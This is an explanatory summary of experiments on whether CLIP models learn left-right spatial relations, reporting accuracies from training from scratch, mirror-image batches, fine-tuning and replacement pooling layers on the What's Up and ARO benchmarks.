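Training on more captions that state spatial relations may not teach CLIP to tell left from right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation from none to all. Accuracy on left and right in What's Up averaged 50.0% and did not rise with that share. Even when every caption stated a relation, the text embeddings for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

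This fits how the contrastive loss works, since a model can usually match a caption by its objects alone. The researchers therefore also added each image's mirror image to the same batch, with the relation word in the caption swapped. Accuracy was between 47% and 53% in three runs, compared with 40% to 49% without the mirror images. Fine-tuning an existing model on 256,000 pairs in three ways gave accuracies between 48.5% and 51.5%, although one of these models had learned its synthetic training scenes almost perfectly.

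The experiments were small compared with CLIP's original training, so they do not show that larger ones would fail. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also cite two studies in which training helped. Hoehing and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic images with left-right swaps in the same batch, which raised accuracy on photographs from 49% to 56–57%. Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) trained small encoders that learned left and right, but only in a one-dimensional artificial world. The tests also differed, since Hoehing and colleagues had the model choose a caption for an image, while Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had it choose an image for a caption.

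Gains were larger on the relation part of ARO. LABCLIP raised CLIP's accuracy from 63% to 82%, and NegCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model on captions with swapped words, reached 81%. Wei and colleagues' test with shuffled images suggests that much of this gain may come from the captions. Koishigarina and colleagues also report that LABCLIP improves on a spatial test when they train it with spatial data. But a linear map can use only information that survives pooling, and on cluttered photographs the probes detected no left-right information in the image embedding.

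Training a model on the patch features avoids that limit, but the model can still fail on new images. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained a replacement for the pooling step on 47,000 pasted-together scenes. It scored at least 98% on new scenes of the same kind, but only 45% to 59% on What's Up in 29 of 30 versions. The similarity map by Kang and colleagues did transfer from synthetic scenes to What's Up. This may be because its network receives only similarities between words and patches, so it has less opportunity to memorise what the training objects look like.
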